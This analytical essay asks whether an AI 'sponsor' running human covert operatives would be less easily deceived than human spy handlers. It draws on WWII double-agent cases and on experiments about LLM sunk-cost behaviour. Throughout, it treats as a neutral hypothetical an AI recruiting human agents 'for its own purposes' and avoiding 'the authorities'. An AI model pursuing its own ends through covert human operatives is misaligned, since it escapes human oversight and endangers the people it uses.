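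Being able to explain what a sunk cost is would not do much to help a model ignore one, either. Arkes and Blumer gave economics students a problem about choosing between two prepaid ski trips, and those who had studied sunk costs that term were no better at ignoring them than psychology students who had never taken an economics course. Only experiments on the models themselves can show whether they have learned to let sunk costs influence their decisions.

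### Wishful thinking

Wanting something to be true and expecting it to be true usually go together, which makes wishful thinking hard to tell from confirmation bias. To separate the two, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, asked 900 people which candidate they wanted to win the 2016 American presidential election and which they thought would win, then showed them evidence about the likely result. Participants changed their forecasts more when the evidence favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not it agreed with their original forecast.

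Identity may have a similar effect. *Pro-Science Beliefs* recounts research by Kahan and colleagues in which the most reflective American liberals and conservatives were further apart on climate change than the less reflective ones. One reading is that good reasoners are better at fitting evidence to their side's views, though other psychologists doubt that political motives are directly responsible. If that reading is right, an AI sponsor's intelligence would not protect it unless it also lacked the motive.

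An AI sponsor would probably be less easily deceived than a human handler in some respects. It belongs to no service whose honour is at stake, and it has not spent years worrying about an operative's safety. Kühlenthal's letters to Garbo express much warmth and gratitude, and a system that felt neither would have had less reason to excuse a blackmailed courier or an illegible letter.

But psychologists also attribute wishful thinking to things other than emotion. One definition in *Embodied Irrationality*, a philosophical paper on wilful ignorance, lists needs, along with hopes and fears, among the things that compete with evidence. An AI sponsor has such a need, because it depends on its operatives to reach its goal.

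Having a goal doesn't by itself bias an estimate. A chess program aims to win, but this aim doesn't make it overrate lost positions, because its designers built the scoring to predict results. A language model may be more prone to this bias. It may estimate an operative's loyalty in the same stretch of reasoning in which it justifies the next step of its plan, and the plan could then influence the estimate.

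### The same standard and a complete memory

A machine might not only lack the motives that misled human handlers but also judge operatives more evenly. A human handler might forgive a favourite for missing a deadline but suspect a newcomer who did the same, whereas a machine could give both lapses the same weight.

But judging every operative by the same standard helps only if the standard is right. An AI sponsor that treated detailed reports as a strong sign of honesty would make that mistake with every operative, whereas among twenty human handlers a few might be suspicious by temperament. A uniform standard is also easier for an opponent to learn. Mulligan makes a related point about case officers who use AI to plan their movements. Security services can use the same tools to predict those plans, so he wants officers to add "independent, idiosyncratic, human judgment". An opponent with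 access to the sponsor's model could similarly find out what sort of story it accepts. Language models are also not always consistent, since rewording a question can change their answer.

The claim about memory is firmer. *The Digital Case Officer*, a 2025 study by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, lists verbatim recall of past conversations as one advantage of an AI officer. This could correct a human weakness. Umphres suggests that people grow more confident in their earlier judgements because they tend to forget the evidence against them. A system that could search three years of messages would have a better chance of noticing that a fabricator had placed the same invented source in two different ministries.

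An AI sponsor would have less of an advantage against a doubled operative whose controllers keep good records. SCSP observes that a language model can maintain a complicated false story over many conversations without slipping up. If the operative's controllers used one too, the sponsor might find no contradictions.

### What intelligence writers propose

SCSP, like Mulligan, writes about AI systems that would help human officers judge their sources, not about an AI that directs human operatives for its own purposes.

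Mulligan, a RAND researcher who served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, but he cautions that performance in the field would "doubtless be less impressive". Even at 98% accuracy, if one agent in fifty were a double agent and the system were equally accurate for liars and truth-tellers, half of the agents it flagged would be loyal. The system also relies on facial movements, gaze and head position, so a sponsor that knew its operatives only through text could not use it.

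Mulligan's other proposals depend more on gathering evidence than on clever judgement. AI-controlled drones could check whether an agent works where he claims to and meets the people he says he meets, more cheaply and safely than a surveillance team could. An AI officer could also handle the first conversation with walk-ins, people who turn up offering secrets. Most are unhelpful, and some are "dangles", sent by an opposing service in the hope that they will be recruited. Mulligan expects that current systems could already help identify some problem cases and that better ones might recognise dangles. His main concern with walk-ins is to avoid exposing human officers to dangerous people.

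SCSP goes further and envisages a system that would check the accuracy of an asset's reporting in real time against everything headquarters knows. It also proposes real-time analysis of whether the asset is being deceptive. The study, which drew on workshops with former intelligence officers and people from the AI industry, opens with a story written by a language model about an AI system called MARA. When a possible recruit's device briefly connects to a network linked to cyber-espionage, MARA raises its estimate of the risk and recommends a delay, and the human officer agrees.

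The story is fiction, so it can't show that such a system would notice the right things. SCSP's own recommendations are more cautious. They leave "nuanced judgments about human character" to people, require human approval for recruitment and risky tasks, and add a second human reviewer to look for counter-intelligence problems. SCSP also asks who would be responsible if a source recruited by an AI supplied fabricated intelligence that led to disaster, so it doesn't assume the AI would catch the deception.

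Both proposals therefore give the view only partial support. Their case for AI rests much more on memory, scale and cheap surveillance than on a lack of ambition or pride. An AI sponsor might have the same memory and scale, but it would lack the headquarters files and the human reviewer.

### Review by a fresh copy

One argument for an AI sponsor is that it could hand a case at any time to a decision-maker with no history in it. Psychologists have long recommended that one person make the first decision and another decide whether to continue, because the second has no earlier decision to justify. Human organisations find this slow and expensive, and the person being replaced usually briefs the newcomer. An AI system could start a new copy of itself with an empty memory and show it only the reports, without telling it how much the operative had cost or that an earlier copy had vouched for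 him.

The human evidence for this remedy is mildly encouraging. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested separating the two decisions in a working organisation and found conditional support. But Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious Entrapment*, showed how it can fail. In one experiment, students took over from a manager who had hired an employee whose work turned out badly. Students who had first imagined a day through the manager's eyes were more generous with that employee's pay and holidays than students who had not. In another, economics students who had just written about working with others put more money into a stranger's failing investment than those who had written about working alone, and felt worse about themselves when they learned of the failure. The paper's three experiments had between 33 and 55 participants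 each, so the results need repeating.

It is unclear whether an AI would show this effect. A copy is about as closely connected to its predecessor as anything could be, so it might. But if the effect works through people's feelings about themselves, as the last experiment suggests, a system without such feelings would not show it.

The case file could also bias the new copy. If it includes notes in which the first copy described an operative as forgetful, the new copy starts with the same innocent explanation that SOE seems to have adopted for missing security checks. Providing only the raw reports would avoid this, but they could be too long to review often, and any summary would bring back some of the first copy's judgement.

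Even with a clean file, copies of one model have the same training and may make the same mistakes. Suppose that a reviewer misses 30% of doubled operatives. If three reviewers erred independently, all three would miss only 2.7%. Now suppose that the reviewers are copies of one model. In 20% of cases, every copy misses the doubled operative because of a shared blind spot, and in the other 80%, each copy independently misses one in eight. A single copy still misses 30% overall, but three copies together miss 20.2%, and a hundred would still miss 20%. These figures are invented, but in one trial an AI supervisor did share the blind spots of the AI system it was supervising. A fresh copy can remove the effects of a history with an operative, but it can't provide a second opinion the way a different person might.

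## The view that an unbiased sponsor would be deceived as well

A fresh copy of an AI sponsor would read the same reports as the old one, so if an opponent decides what goes into them, the new copy would also see only what the opponent wants it to see. Some people would say that handlers went wrong mainly because opponents controlled their information in this way. They could accept that the handlers reasoned badly and still think that better reasoning would have made little difference.

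### Why controllers pass on the truth

Building up a double agent's standing took time, and Masterman wrote that a lie usually had to follow a long period of truthful reporting. An agent who answered German questions truthfully, however, might give away something useful. From January 1941, a committee chaired by Masterman met every week to weigh the harm that releasing each piece of information might do against what the agent might achieve later. The harm was usually modest, and MI5 established many of its double agents without giving away anything especially secret.

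MI5 also made sure the reports read like a real spy's. An agent told to inspect factories in Wolverhampton went there if he could and was as careful about his safety as a real spy would be, so his report had the details and gaps the Germans would expect. When the Germans asked another agent how his dead grandmother's estate had been divided, he could answer because by then he was helping the British willingly. Masterman thought this exchange must have made the Germans trust him more. The answers were good evidence of his identity, but a willing double agent could give them as easily as an agent still loyal to Germany.

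True reports should still raise trust a little. A loyal agent passes on whatever he finds, whereas a controlling service has to hold back or distort some of it, so a doubled agent's reports will usually be true slightly less often. A true report should count for more if it harms the other side. Loyal and doubled agents are about equally likely to pass on a fact from a newspaper, but a loyal agent is much more likely to pass on one that leads to the other side losing a ship. Even such a report is not conclusive. Begoum warned that the Soviet services would sacrifice valuable information to make an important double agent credible.

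### Ten true reports and one warning

The earlier handler thinks there is a 20% chance that his agent is doubled, which is odds of 0.25. If each report has a 0.8 probability of proving true when the agent is loyal and 0.7 when he is doubled, a true report has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.8, or 0.875. Ten independent true reports multiply the odds by 0.875^10, or about 0.26. This lowers the odds to 0.066 and the handler's suspicion to about 6%.

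Now the handler sees the warning sign that is ten times more likely to come from a doubled agent than from a loyal one. The odds that the agent has been doubled rise to 0.66, a probability of about 40%. Without the ten reports, the same sign would have raised the probability to 71%. He has reasoned correctly, but he still thinks the agent is probably loyal.

| How the handler treats the sign | Suspicion without the ten reports | Suspicion after the ten reports |
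|---|---|---|
| Gives it full weight | 71% | 40% |
| Ignores it | 20% | 6% |

The ten reports lower an impartial handler's suspicion by 31 percentage points, and ignoring the warning sign leaves suspicion another 34 points lower, so bias roughly doubles the damage in this example. Bias does much more harm if the warnings continue. A second independent sign of the same strength would raise the impartial handler's suspicion to 87%, while a handler who explained away both signs would still be at 6%. To offset each sign for an impartial handler, the opponent would need to supply about 17 more true reports.

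The calculation favours the opponent in one respect, because it treats the ten reports as independent when a single service may have chosen them all. Suppose instead that half of controlling services are patient and pass on the truth with a probability of 0.8, as a loyal agent would, while the rest do so with a probability of 0.6, which keeps the average at 0.7. Ten true reports then nearly rule out an impatient service but are no evidence against a patient one. Suspicion falls only to about 12%, and the warning sign raises it to 57%. No number of true reports can push it below 11%. An AI sponsor would remain this suspicious only if it understood how a patient opponent behaves, and being unbiased would not give it that understanding.

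### Errors that need no motive

Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, separates biases caused by self-interest from biases caused by how the mind handles information. As an example of the second kind, people tend to judge a source as either reliable or unreliable, and then treat a report that is 80% likely to be true as certain. A conclusion that requires five independent reports of that kind all to be true has only a 33% chance of being right, even though each report looks sound.

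Impressions can also outlast the evidence for them. In an experiment that Heuer describes, people tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. The researchers gave them good or bad results at random and later told them the results were random. Both the participants and people who had only watched kept their impressions of the participants' ability. Heuer infers that a double agent's information may go on influencing a service even after the service learns that the other side controlled him. An AI sponsor could have a similar problem, even without human psychology, if it saved its conclusions but not which reports they came from.

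He also cites research by Barton Whaley, a scholar of military deception, on 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases in which someone attempted it, although there was some warning every time. In ten of the cases, detailed plans of attack reached the enemy in advance. The enemy believed all five sets that were fake and rejected four of the five that were genuine, so it was wrong nine times out of ten, far more often than if it had guessed.

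Heuer's explanation is that deceivers usually tell targets what those targets already expect. Whaley found that deceivers exploited the target's preconceptions in 79% of the cases. A deceiver can write a fake plan to fit those preconceptions, but a real plan for a surprise attack probably won't fit them. Whaley's cases may exaggerate how badly people judge such plans, though. An enemy who recognises a genuine plan is less likely to be surprised, so the case is less likely to enter a collection of surprises.

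Every case included warnings, which suggests that the deceivers never controlled everything their targets saw, but an impartial reader might not have acted on those warnings. Abraham Ben-Zvi studied five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor and the Arab attack on Israel in 1973, and concluded that specific signs of an attack deserve more weight against long-held assumptions. Heuer objects that Ben-Zvi left out the alarms that analysts had rightly dismissed. A reader who gives every warning more weight will catch more attacks but will also raise more false alarms.

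### When to drop an agent one doubts

A sponsor may think that an operative is probably doubled and still have good reason to keep him. Let p be the probability that he is doubled, K the cost of keeping a doubled operative and L the cost of losing a loyal one. The expected cost of keeping him is p × K, and the expected cost of dropping him is (1 − p) × L. Dropping him is therefore the better choice when

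p > L / (L + K)

If L is 1 and K is 4, the threshold is 20%. A sponsor with 40% suspicion should drop the operative, because the expected loss is 1.6 from keeping him and 0.6 from dropping him. If L is 4 and K is 1, the threshold is 80%. At 40% suspicion, the expected loss is then 0.4 from keeping him and 2.4 from dropping him, so the sponsor should keep him, and should still do so at 71%.

A sponsor with few operatives might have a high L, because each one would be hard to replace. It could rationally keep an operative it doubted, though to an outsider this would look like wishful thinking. The decision is rational if the sponsor still puts the probability at 40% and discounts his reports accordingly. K might also be high, since a doubled operative could lead the authorities to the sponsor. Only the ratio of L to K matters, so multiplying both by ten would not change the threshold.

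Bias changes the decision to keep or drop an agent only if the threshold for dropping him lies between the biased and impartial estimates of the chance of deception. In the example, the handler who ignores the warning sign estimates a 6% chance and the impartial handler estimates 40%. If the threshold is 20%, only the impartial handler drops the agent, but if it is 80%, both keep him. A sponsor short of operatives might set a high threshold, so an opponent might be able to deceive it even if it were unbiased.

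Human services sometimes keep agents they know the other side controls. Begoum gives several reasons, including keeping a captured agent alive, learning how the other side runs its double agents and distracting attention from other operations. K is low in such cases because the service no longer believes what the agent tells it. A historian who knew only that the agent had been kept might wrongly conclude that the service had been fooled.

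The Abwehr officer who preferred a controlled agent to none would have suffered himself if he had lost the agent, whereas the harm from keeping the agent fell mainly on the German army. An AI sponsor acting for its own ends would suffer both harms itself, so it would have less reason to keep an agent whose reports harmed it.

### Nosenko and the opposite error

A sponsor could avoid being deceived by trusting nobody, but then it could not use honest operatives either. The CIA made the mistake of distrusting an honest source with Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who first approached it in Geneva in 1962 and defected in 1964. He said that the KGB had not recruited Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin. James Angleton, the CIA's head of counter-intelligence, trusted an earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, who had warned that the KGB would send false defectors after him. Angleton and officers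 in the CIA's Soviet division decided that Nosenko was one of them. The agency confined him for more than three years and later cleared him.

After Golitsyn's warning, almost nothing Nosenko said could help him, because the KGB might have supplied any true statement to build him up and any false one might have been a slip in his cover story. Heuer observes that people who assume deception can make almost any evidence fit it, and cites Nosenko's case as an example. Honest defectors also forget dates and exaggerate their importance, so an ordinary mistake should have a likelihood ratio of about 1. An officer who instead gives each of ten mistakes a ratio of 1.2 will go from 20% suspicion to 61%, although no single judgement looks unreasonable.

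A CIA memorandum of March 1964 compared Nosenko with other Soviet bloc officers who were known to be genuine, and argued that the little useful intelligence he had produced was enough by itself to cast doubt on him. The comparison was sensible, but a later critic inside the agency said that the memorandum was wrong about what he had produced and that nobody had consulted the three people best qualified to judge it. An impartial reader who relied on the memorandum would also have become too suspicious.

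In a later essay, *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987), Heuer sorted the arguments about the case by method. Some people asked whether the Soviets had a motive for sending a false defector. Others looked for anomalies in Nosenko's story, compared it with information from a source they trusted, estimated what the Soviets would have sacrificed by sending him, or asked what each theory predicted about later events.

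None of these methods is reliable by itself. A motive for deception is easy to imagine, and honest people's stories contain anomalies too. A comparison with a trusted source is only as reliable as that source, here Golitsyn. Estimating what the KGB would have sacrificed seems more promising, because Nosenko had provided leads to hidden microphones in the American embassy in Moscow and to Soviet agents in the West. His doubters replied that the KGB must have known these secrets were already lost. Heuer concluded that Nosenko was genuine.

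In later years, Angleton kept using Nosenko as support for his belief in large-scale Soviet deception. But that belief was part of the reason for suspecting Nosenko, so he was in effect counting the same evidence twice. An AI sponsor could make this mistake if it recorded a suspicion and later treated its own note as new evidence.

Taking the wrong side in the dispute could also harm an officer's career. According to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, Heuer feared in 1975 that his position on Nosenko would prevent his promotion in the CIA's operations branch.

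How much the affair damaged the CIA's other work is unclear. The CIA later reviewed what critics called the "Monster Plot", the vast deception that Angleton and others suspected. The reviewers had no time to study in depth how belief in the plot affected the recruitment and running of human sources against the Soviet Union, and the people they consulted disagreed about the effect.

Warning a reader to watch for deception may not help much either. Heuer argues that such a warning often makes people more sceptical of all the evidence, so they rely more on what they already believed. If the deception fits those beliefs, they will dismiss the evidence against it. In November 1977, for example, Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announcement of a visit to Jerusalem was probably meant to hide preparations for an Egyptian attack. Sadat made the visit, and less than two years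 later he made peace with Israel.

### What an impartial reader would have caught

The four earlier cases give the view mixed support. Englandspiel counts against it most clearly, because the missing security checks would probably have led an impartial reader to suspect German control within weeks or months.

The Curveball case counts against the view for a different reason. No opponent controlled what the American analysts saw. An impartial reader could not have proved from the reports alone that Curveball was lying, but the evidence against the mobile plants should have kept that reader from being highly confident that they existed.

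The Cuban case can't settle the matter without a record of what warnings the CIA received.

Garbo's case best supports this view, because an impartial reader of his messages probably could not have been confident before the Normandy landings that he was working for the British. Even a false report did not necessarily expose an agent. The British repeatedly used double agents to suggest that an invasion of Norway was coming, and expected the agents to lose the Germans' trust when it did not. Masterman says they usually kept it. The Germans could suppose that the agent had exaggerated, that the Allies had changed their plans, or that the British had fooled an honest agent with dummy landing craft. An honest agent who saw the dummies would have sent the same report, so the false alarm was weak evidence of disloyalty.

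Even if the Germans thought Garbo was an honest agent whom the British had fooled, they should have trusted his reports less, because the British could fool him again. By late August 1944, when the promised attack near Calais had not come, an impartial reader could have still believed that Garbo was loyal but stopped relying on him, since the accuracy of a report matters more to a sponsor's decisions than the honesty of the person who sent it.

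Masterman also thought that the German handlers' motives had helped the British. When other Germans doubted an agent, his handler was always his main defender, because the handler's prestige and probably his income depended on the agent. Handlers often sent reports to their superiors without examining them closely, and the superiors seldom knew a case well enough to spot a contradiction. An AI sponsor that read every report itself would avoid this problem.

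The British also had advantages that few opponents could expect. Masterman attributed their success partly to extraordinary good luck, including Britain's isolation from the Continent after June 1940, which made it much easier to keep out other spies. The Germans still had aerial photographs, intercepted radio messages, prisoners, newspapers and neutral embassies as sources. An AI sponsor's access to similar independent sources would depend on what it can check online and how much of that the authorities can shape.

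Better judgement could also have helped the deceivers. MI5 once ran a double agent with deliberate, blatant mistakes so that the Germans would realise he was under British control. It hoped they would get a false idea of how the British ran double agents and conclude that their other agents were genuine. The plan failed because the Germans went on trusting him. An impartial reader would almost certainly have noticed the mistakes, and might then have trusted the rest of MI5's double agents more.

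## Whether language models persist with failing courses of action

An impartial sponsor would drop an operative once his prospects no longer justified keeping him, regardless of how much it had already spent on him. No published experiment seems to have tested a language model on that decision, but in several, models had to decide whether to continue a failing investment or a fruitless search. Their results appear to conflict. In one, past spending had no effect on the decision. In another, a model gave more than two-thirds of its budget to a failing division. In a third, most models changed course less often after a record of wasted work.

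### Models deciding alone

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted Staw's investment exercise for o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. This is an early result on a single model that newer ones have long since overtaken. The model played a financial executive splitting $20 million between two divisions, one of which had received $10 million five years earlier. In half of the 2,000 trials, the model had made that first investment itself, and the prompt included a warning that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on sound judgement. In the other half, it inherited a predecessor's choice.

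When the first investment had gone badly, o4-mini gave the same division an average of $4.65 million if it had chosen the division itself and $5.18 million if it had inherited it. When the investment had gone well, the averages were $14.41 million and $14.19 million respectively. The model therefore invested less after a failure than after a success, and slightly less still if it had chosen the failing division itself. In contrast, people in the replication by Dhanda and colleagues gave a failing division more if they had chosen it themselves.

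The half-million gap between the model's own failures and inherited ones may not mean much, because the two groups may not have backed each division equally often. The predecessor's division was random, while the model picked its own. Still, a threat to its job didn't make o4-mini defend its first choice, which gives some support to the view that career pressure affects models less than human handlers.

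In a second experiment, the model acted as a consultant to a vice-president with a plan for the next $20 million. After a division had failed, the model endorsed none of 500 plans to reinvest in it and only 63 of 500 plans to move the money elsewhere. After a division had succeeded, it endorsed only 28 of 500 plans to stay with it, but 429 of 500 plans to move the money away. A model that was following the results would be unlikely to give this advice. Barkett and colleagues also describe the same figures both as agreement with the vice-president's plan and as support for escalation. For both reasons, the model's refusal to endorse reinvestment after a failure is weak evidence about sunk costs.

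Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested for the effect under more conditions and found even less of it. He gave gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, business decisions with and without a sentence about money already spent. He varied whether the prompt named the psychological effect, whether the story was the textbook one or an invented one, and whether the model had no personality, an agreeable one or a sceptical one. Each of the twelve combinations had 160 responses. In nine of them, the sentence about past spending made no difference to how often the model continued. In the other three, the difference was one, two or three responses. Bose puts the human effect at about 35 percentage points.

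The naming condition makes this more convincing. When Bose told the same model, gpt-oss-120B, that it was taking part in a replication of Asch's conformity experiment, in which people go along with a group's obviously wrong answer, it went along with the group 83.3% of the time. It never did so without the name. The model could therefore act out a famous bias when given the experiment's name, yet it did not act out the tendency to persist with a failing course of action.

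But Bose's prompts also stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective. A model given this information can hardly choose wrongly, but nobody tells a handler that his agent has poor prospects. The blunt wording doesn't fully explain why the models differed from people, though, because Arkes and Blumer's airline exercise was almost as blunt and most of their students still chose to finish the plane.

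### What the wider surveys report

The largest survey is an older one, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). It ran 30,000 tests for 30 biases on 20 models, all in the role of a manager. Each bias was scored from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and a negative score means the reverse of the human pattern. Escalation of commitment averaged 0.07, with individual models ranging from about zero to 0.17. A program that picked answers at random scored 0.01. Nineteen of the other biases were stronger on average. The models scored −0.42 for status quo bias, which means they tended to prefer change.

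*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the survey as showing that models recommend continuing failing projects when someone mentions sunk costs. An average of 0.07 supports only a much weaker claim, that models lean slightly that way. The paper's own tests of three models can't settle the question, because they combine sunk costs with anchoring, base-rate neglect and status quo bias in a single score. Bose cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro that found weak to negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models, close to what Malberg and colleagues measured. Barkett and colleagues call their study the first investigation of escalation in language models, but the survey had included escalation a year earlier.

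A low average can hide large differences between models. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a test that psychologists designed to detect when people persist with goals they would do better to abandon. Over repeated rounds, players accept offers of different numbers of animals. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people did, while other models ranged from one extreme to the other. One of them, Centaur, switched goals more often than normal, perhaps partly because it often failed to name a valid option. Claims about how AI treats sunk costs should therefore specify the model.

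### A role with human stakes

When it played an ordinary executive, o4-mini cut its losses, but it favored a declining division over one gaining momentum when Barkett and colleagues gave its character a personal stake in the decision. The character was a vice-president of finance who had championed the declining division for more than twenty years. His stock options depended on that division, his job and reputation were at risk, he was going through a divorce, and he had a child's college fees to pay. Across 2,000 trials, the model gave the declining division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget, and in more than 97% of trials it gave at least 60%.

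The experiment had no control group in which the model faced the same two divisions without the story. The researchers compared the result with an even split, which a neutral executive would not necessarily choose. In the first experiment, o4-mini had given failing divisions only about a quarter of the money, so the story may have changed its behaviour by more than the comparison with 50% suggests. The answers also varied less than the number of trials implies. The published quartiles show that at least a quarter were exactly 64.61% and about another quarter were exactly 83.60%.

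It is also doubtful that the model made a mistake. A man whose wealth depends on a division has a selfish reason to fund it, and the model was prompted to weigh the decision as a leader confronting sunk costs and thinking of his legacy. A model that played this man faithfully would favour his division even if it judged the division a bad investment. The experiment recorded how the model spent the money but not how it rated the division's prospects, so the results can't show whether the model misjudged those prospects or favoured the division despite judging them correctly.

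The result suggests one way human motives could reappear in an AI sponsor. A language model has learned from many accounts of people who stand by their protégés, and it can behave the same way when its instructions give it that role. A sponsor whose instructions or notes described it as an operative's loyal, long-standing patron might behave more like Kühlenthal than one that had only a list of reports.

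Barkett and colleagues also had two copies of o4-mini discuss a failed investment over three rounds of messages. When told they were equals who would decide jointly, the copies escalated in 249 of 251 trials (99.2%). When one copy was a vice-president with sole power to decide and the other only advised, they escalated in 115 of 249 (46.2%). If this held up, it would weaken the case for an AI sponsor consulting a copy of itself to check its judgement, because two equals might persuade each other to carry on.

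The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The paper's table gives the average share of money going to the consumer division as 46.2% in one group and 99.2% in the other. These figures duplicate the escalation rates and can't be right, since the paper gives the average over both groups as 48.7%. The comparison with a model deciding alone is also uncertain, because the first experiment measured dollars and this one counted cases. Both copies also knew about the original investment and shared responsibility for it, whereas a fresh copy reading only an operative's reports would do neither.

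### A record of work that led nowhere

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested much newer models on wasted work instead of wasted money. Their experiment is also closer to an AI sponsor's position, because the model has to decide what to look for next.

Each trial uses a set of 19 to 29 short documents about invented people and organisations, so the model can't answer from memory. One tool searches by keyword and returns up to three documents, and another opens a document in full. The model can use these tools twelve times in total before it must answer.

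One question is which organisation the curator of the "Norwick Trials" founded. Finding the answer takes four documents. According to the first, the curator belonged to an observatory's delegation, and according to the second, Dagny Hollman led this delegation and served as curator. According to the third, she left the observatory in 1951 to start an organisation in a town called Harrowgate, and the fourth identifies the organisation as Cobalt Laboratories. A separate trail leads from the organising committee to a woman called Ilsa Kalvane and a company called Meridian Analytics, but never to the answer.

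Before the model began, the researchers inserted ten searches along the false trail into its history, formatted as its own earlier tool use. A long history might distract a model whatever it contained, so they also ran each question with a neutral history of ten searches, of the same form and almost the same length, about documents from neither trail. They counted a change of strategy if at least one of the model's own searches then returned mostly documents from the productive trail.

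With no history, every model got onto the productive route in every world. The table shows how often they did so after each kind of history, in about 200 worlds per model.

| Model | After neutral history | After dead-end history | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 |
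| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% | 63.5 |

Eight of the nine models changed strategy less often after the dead end than after the neutral history. For seven of them the drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 points, so they still changed strategy most of the time. Qwen3-Next usually did not, and two dead-end steps were enough to produce a large drop. Greater ability doesn't seem to protect a model, since Opus 5 was affected about twice as much as the smaller Claude models. A tenth model, Claude Fable 5, was not tested because its safety layer filters out invented tool histories.

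Ten fruitless searches are evidence that a trail is a poor one, so they should make a good investigator more willing to leave it. The models became less willing, as one would expect if the work they had already done made them reluctant to change course. But after the dead-end history, the prompt told the model to "continue your investigation from where you left off", which a model could reasonably take as an instruction to stay on the trail. After the neutral searches there was no trail to stay on, so some of the drop may come from models following the prompt.

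Xiao and Yu also had the models do the wasted work themselves, by rigging the first five searches to favour the false trail. Many trials ended before the model made a sixth search. In the trials that continued, Opus 5 changed strategy in 85% of 199 and Haiku 4.5 in 49% of 76. Qwen3-Next changed in 24 of 25, but only one in eight of its trials got that far. This experiment had no matched neutral version, so we can't tell how much of the persistence came from the wasted work.

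### Whose work it was

Xiao and Yu tested whether models cling more to a dead end when they believe they explored it themselves, as people are thought to do to justify their past choices. They turned the dead-end steps into a short list and placed it before the question. One version called the list the work "you have done so far", and the other called it a previous assistant's notes. No model showed a detectable difference, and for eight of the ten models tested, the researchers could rule out a difference of more than five points in either direction. Qwen3-Next changed strategy eight points less often when the work was someone else's, which is the opposite of what self-justification would predict and could be chance.

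This is good evidence against a large effect of ownership, but the test may have been too easy to reveal a small one. For Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was exactly zero, with the same margin of error that the paper reports when a model changed strategy in every world. So these three probably always left the false trail after reading the list, whoever had supposedly written it. If so, they were much less likely to stay on the trail after a short summary of wasted work than after a full transcript, when all three had sometimes stayed.

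An earlier experiment did find that models hold on more to answers they can see are their own. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models which of two figures was a city's latitude. They then offered advice from a fictitious second model and let the models change their answers. Sometimes the model could see its first answer, and sometimes the researchers had replaced it with "xx". Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see the first one and in 32.5% when it could not.

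Some of those changes were only random variation, because a model asked the same question twice will sometimes answer differently. But when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model, it no longer had this effect. An answer from a similar model should be about as informative as Gemma's own, so Gemma was giving extra weight to its answer because it had produced it.

The two findings can both be true. Kumaran and colleagues showed a model a conclusion it had already stated, while Xiao and Yu showed models a series of steps that had not reached a conclusion. A stated answer may affect a model's later choices in a way that earlier searches do not. The age and size of the models could also explain the difference, and nobody has yet run both tests on the same models.

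Kumaran and colleagues also found an opposite tendency: their models gave much more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed with them, and more than Bayes' theorem allows. A sponsor with both tendencies might keep its opinion of an operative for months while nothing challenged it, then overreact to the first accusation. An opponent could exploit this by accusing an honest operative.

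### A long file on one operative

The results conflict less than they seem to. A model that decides alone and can plainly see the failure shows little sign of continuing to invest in a failing course of action. Most models are somewhat less likely to leave a false trail when they are given a transcript of earlier work on it, whether or not they have anything to justify. The strongest effects come when a prompt gives the model a character with a job, a reputation and a family, but the model may just be playing the role.

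The experiments also differ in how obvious the failure was. Barkett and colleagues showed the model figures for a declining division, and Bose stated outright in the prompts that the project had poor prospects. In Xiao and Yu's worlds, the model had to work out from ten searches without an answer that the trail was a dead end. Persistence appeared in the experiment where failure was hardest to see, and an operative who has changed sides would be harder still to detect. But this is only a guess at why the results differ, because the models differed too. Both studies that found no effect in a model deciding alone used OpenAI models, and the two GPT-5.6 models were among the least affected in Xiao and Yu's experiment.

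An AI sponsor that had paid an operative for two years would thus probably not keep him because of the money already spent. The greater danger is that, if its file holds hundreds of exchanges about deliveries, delays and expenses that all assume he is loyal, its next question is likely to be about the same things. It could weigh every answer correctly and still never look for the evidence that would expose him. SOE did much the same when it received a message without the agent's security check and replied by reminding him to use it.

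Reviewing the case more often might not help much. The dead-end history seems to have kept Opus 5 on the false trail in 15% of worlds, and if something in the file keeps the model on its old line of inquiry, it will tend to do so at each review.

A fresh copy of the sponsor might do better, depending on what it received. The latitude experiment suggests that the copy would overturn a verdict such as "reliable" more readily if it believed the verdict was another system's opinion. Relabelling the whole file as someone else's work would probably help less, since ownership made no detectable difference in Xiao and Yu's test. Shortening the file might reduce its influence, judging by the three models that seem to have ignored the list of steps, but a summary can also pass on its writer's judgement.

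These findings all come from short, artificial tasks. Half of Xiao and Yu's documents are no more than about 18 words long, a correct route always exists, and a keyword search can find it within a few steps. Their false trail also gives the model no real successes, whereas a doubled operative would deliver some along with the lies, and his controllers could add more whenever the sponsor's interest flagged. Ten steps is also very short compared with years of messages. Qwen3-Next had lost most of its flexibility after two steps, while the other models showed smaller declines or none. No one has measured what happens after a hundred steps.

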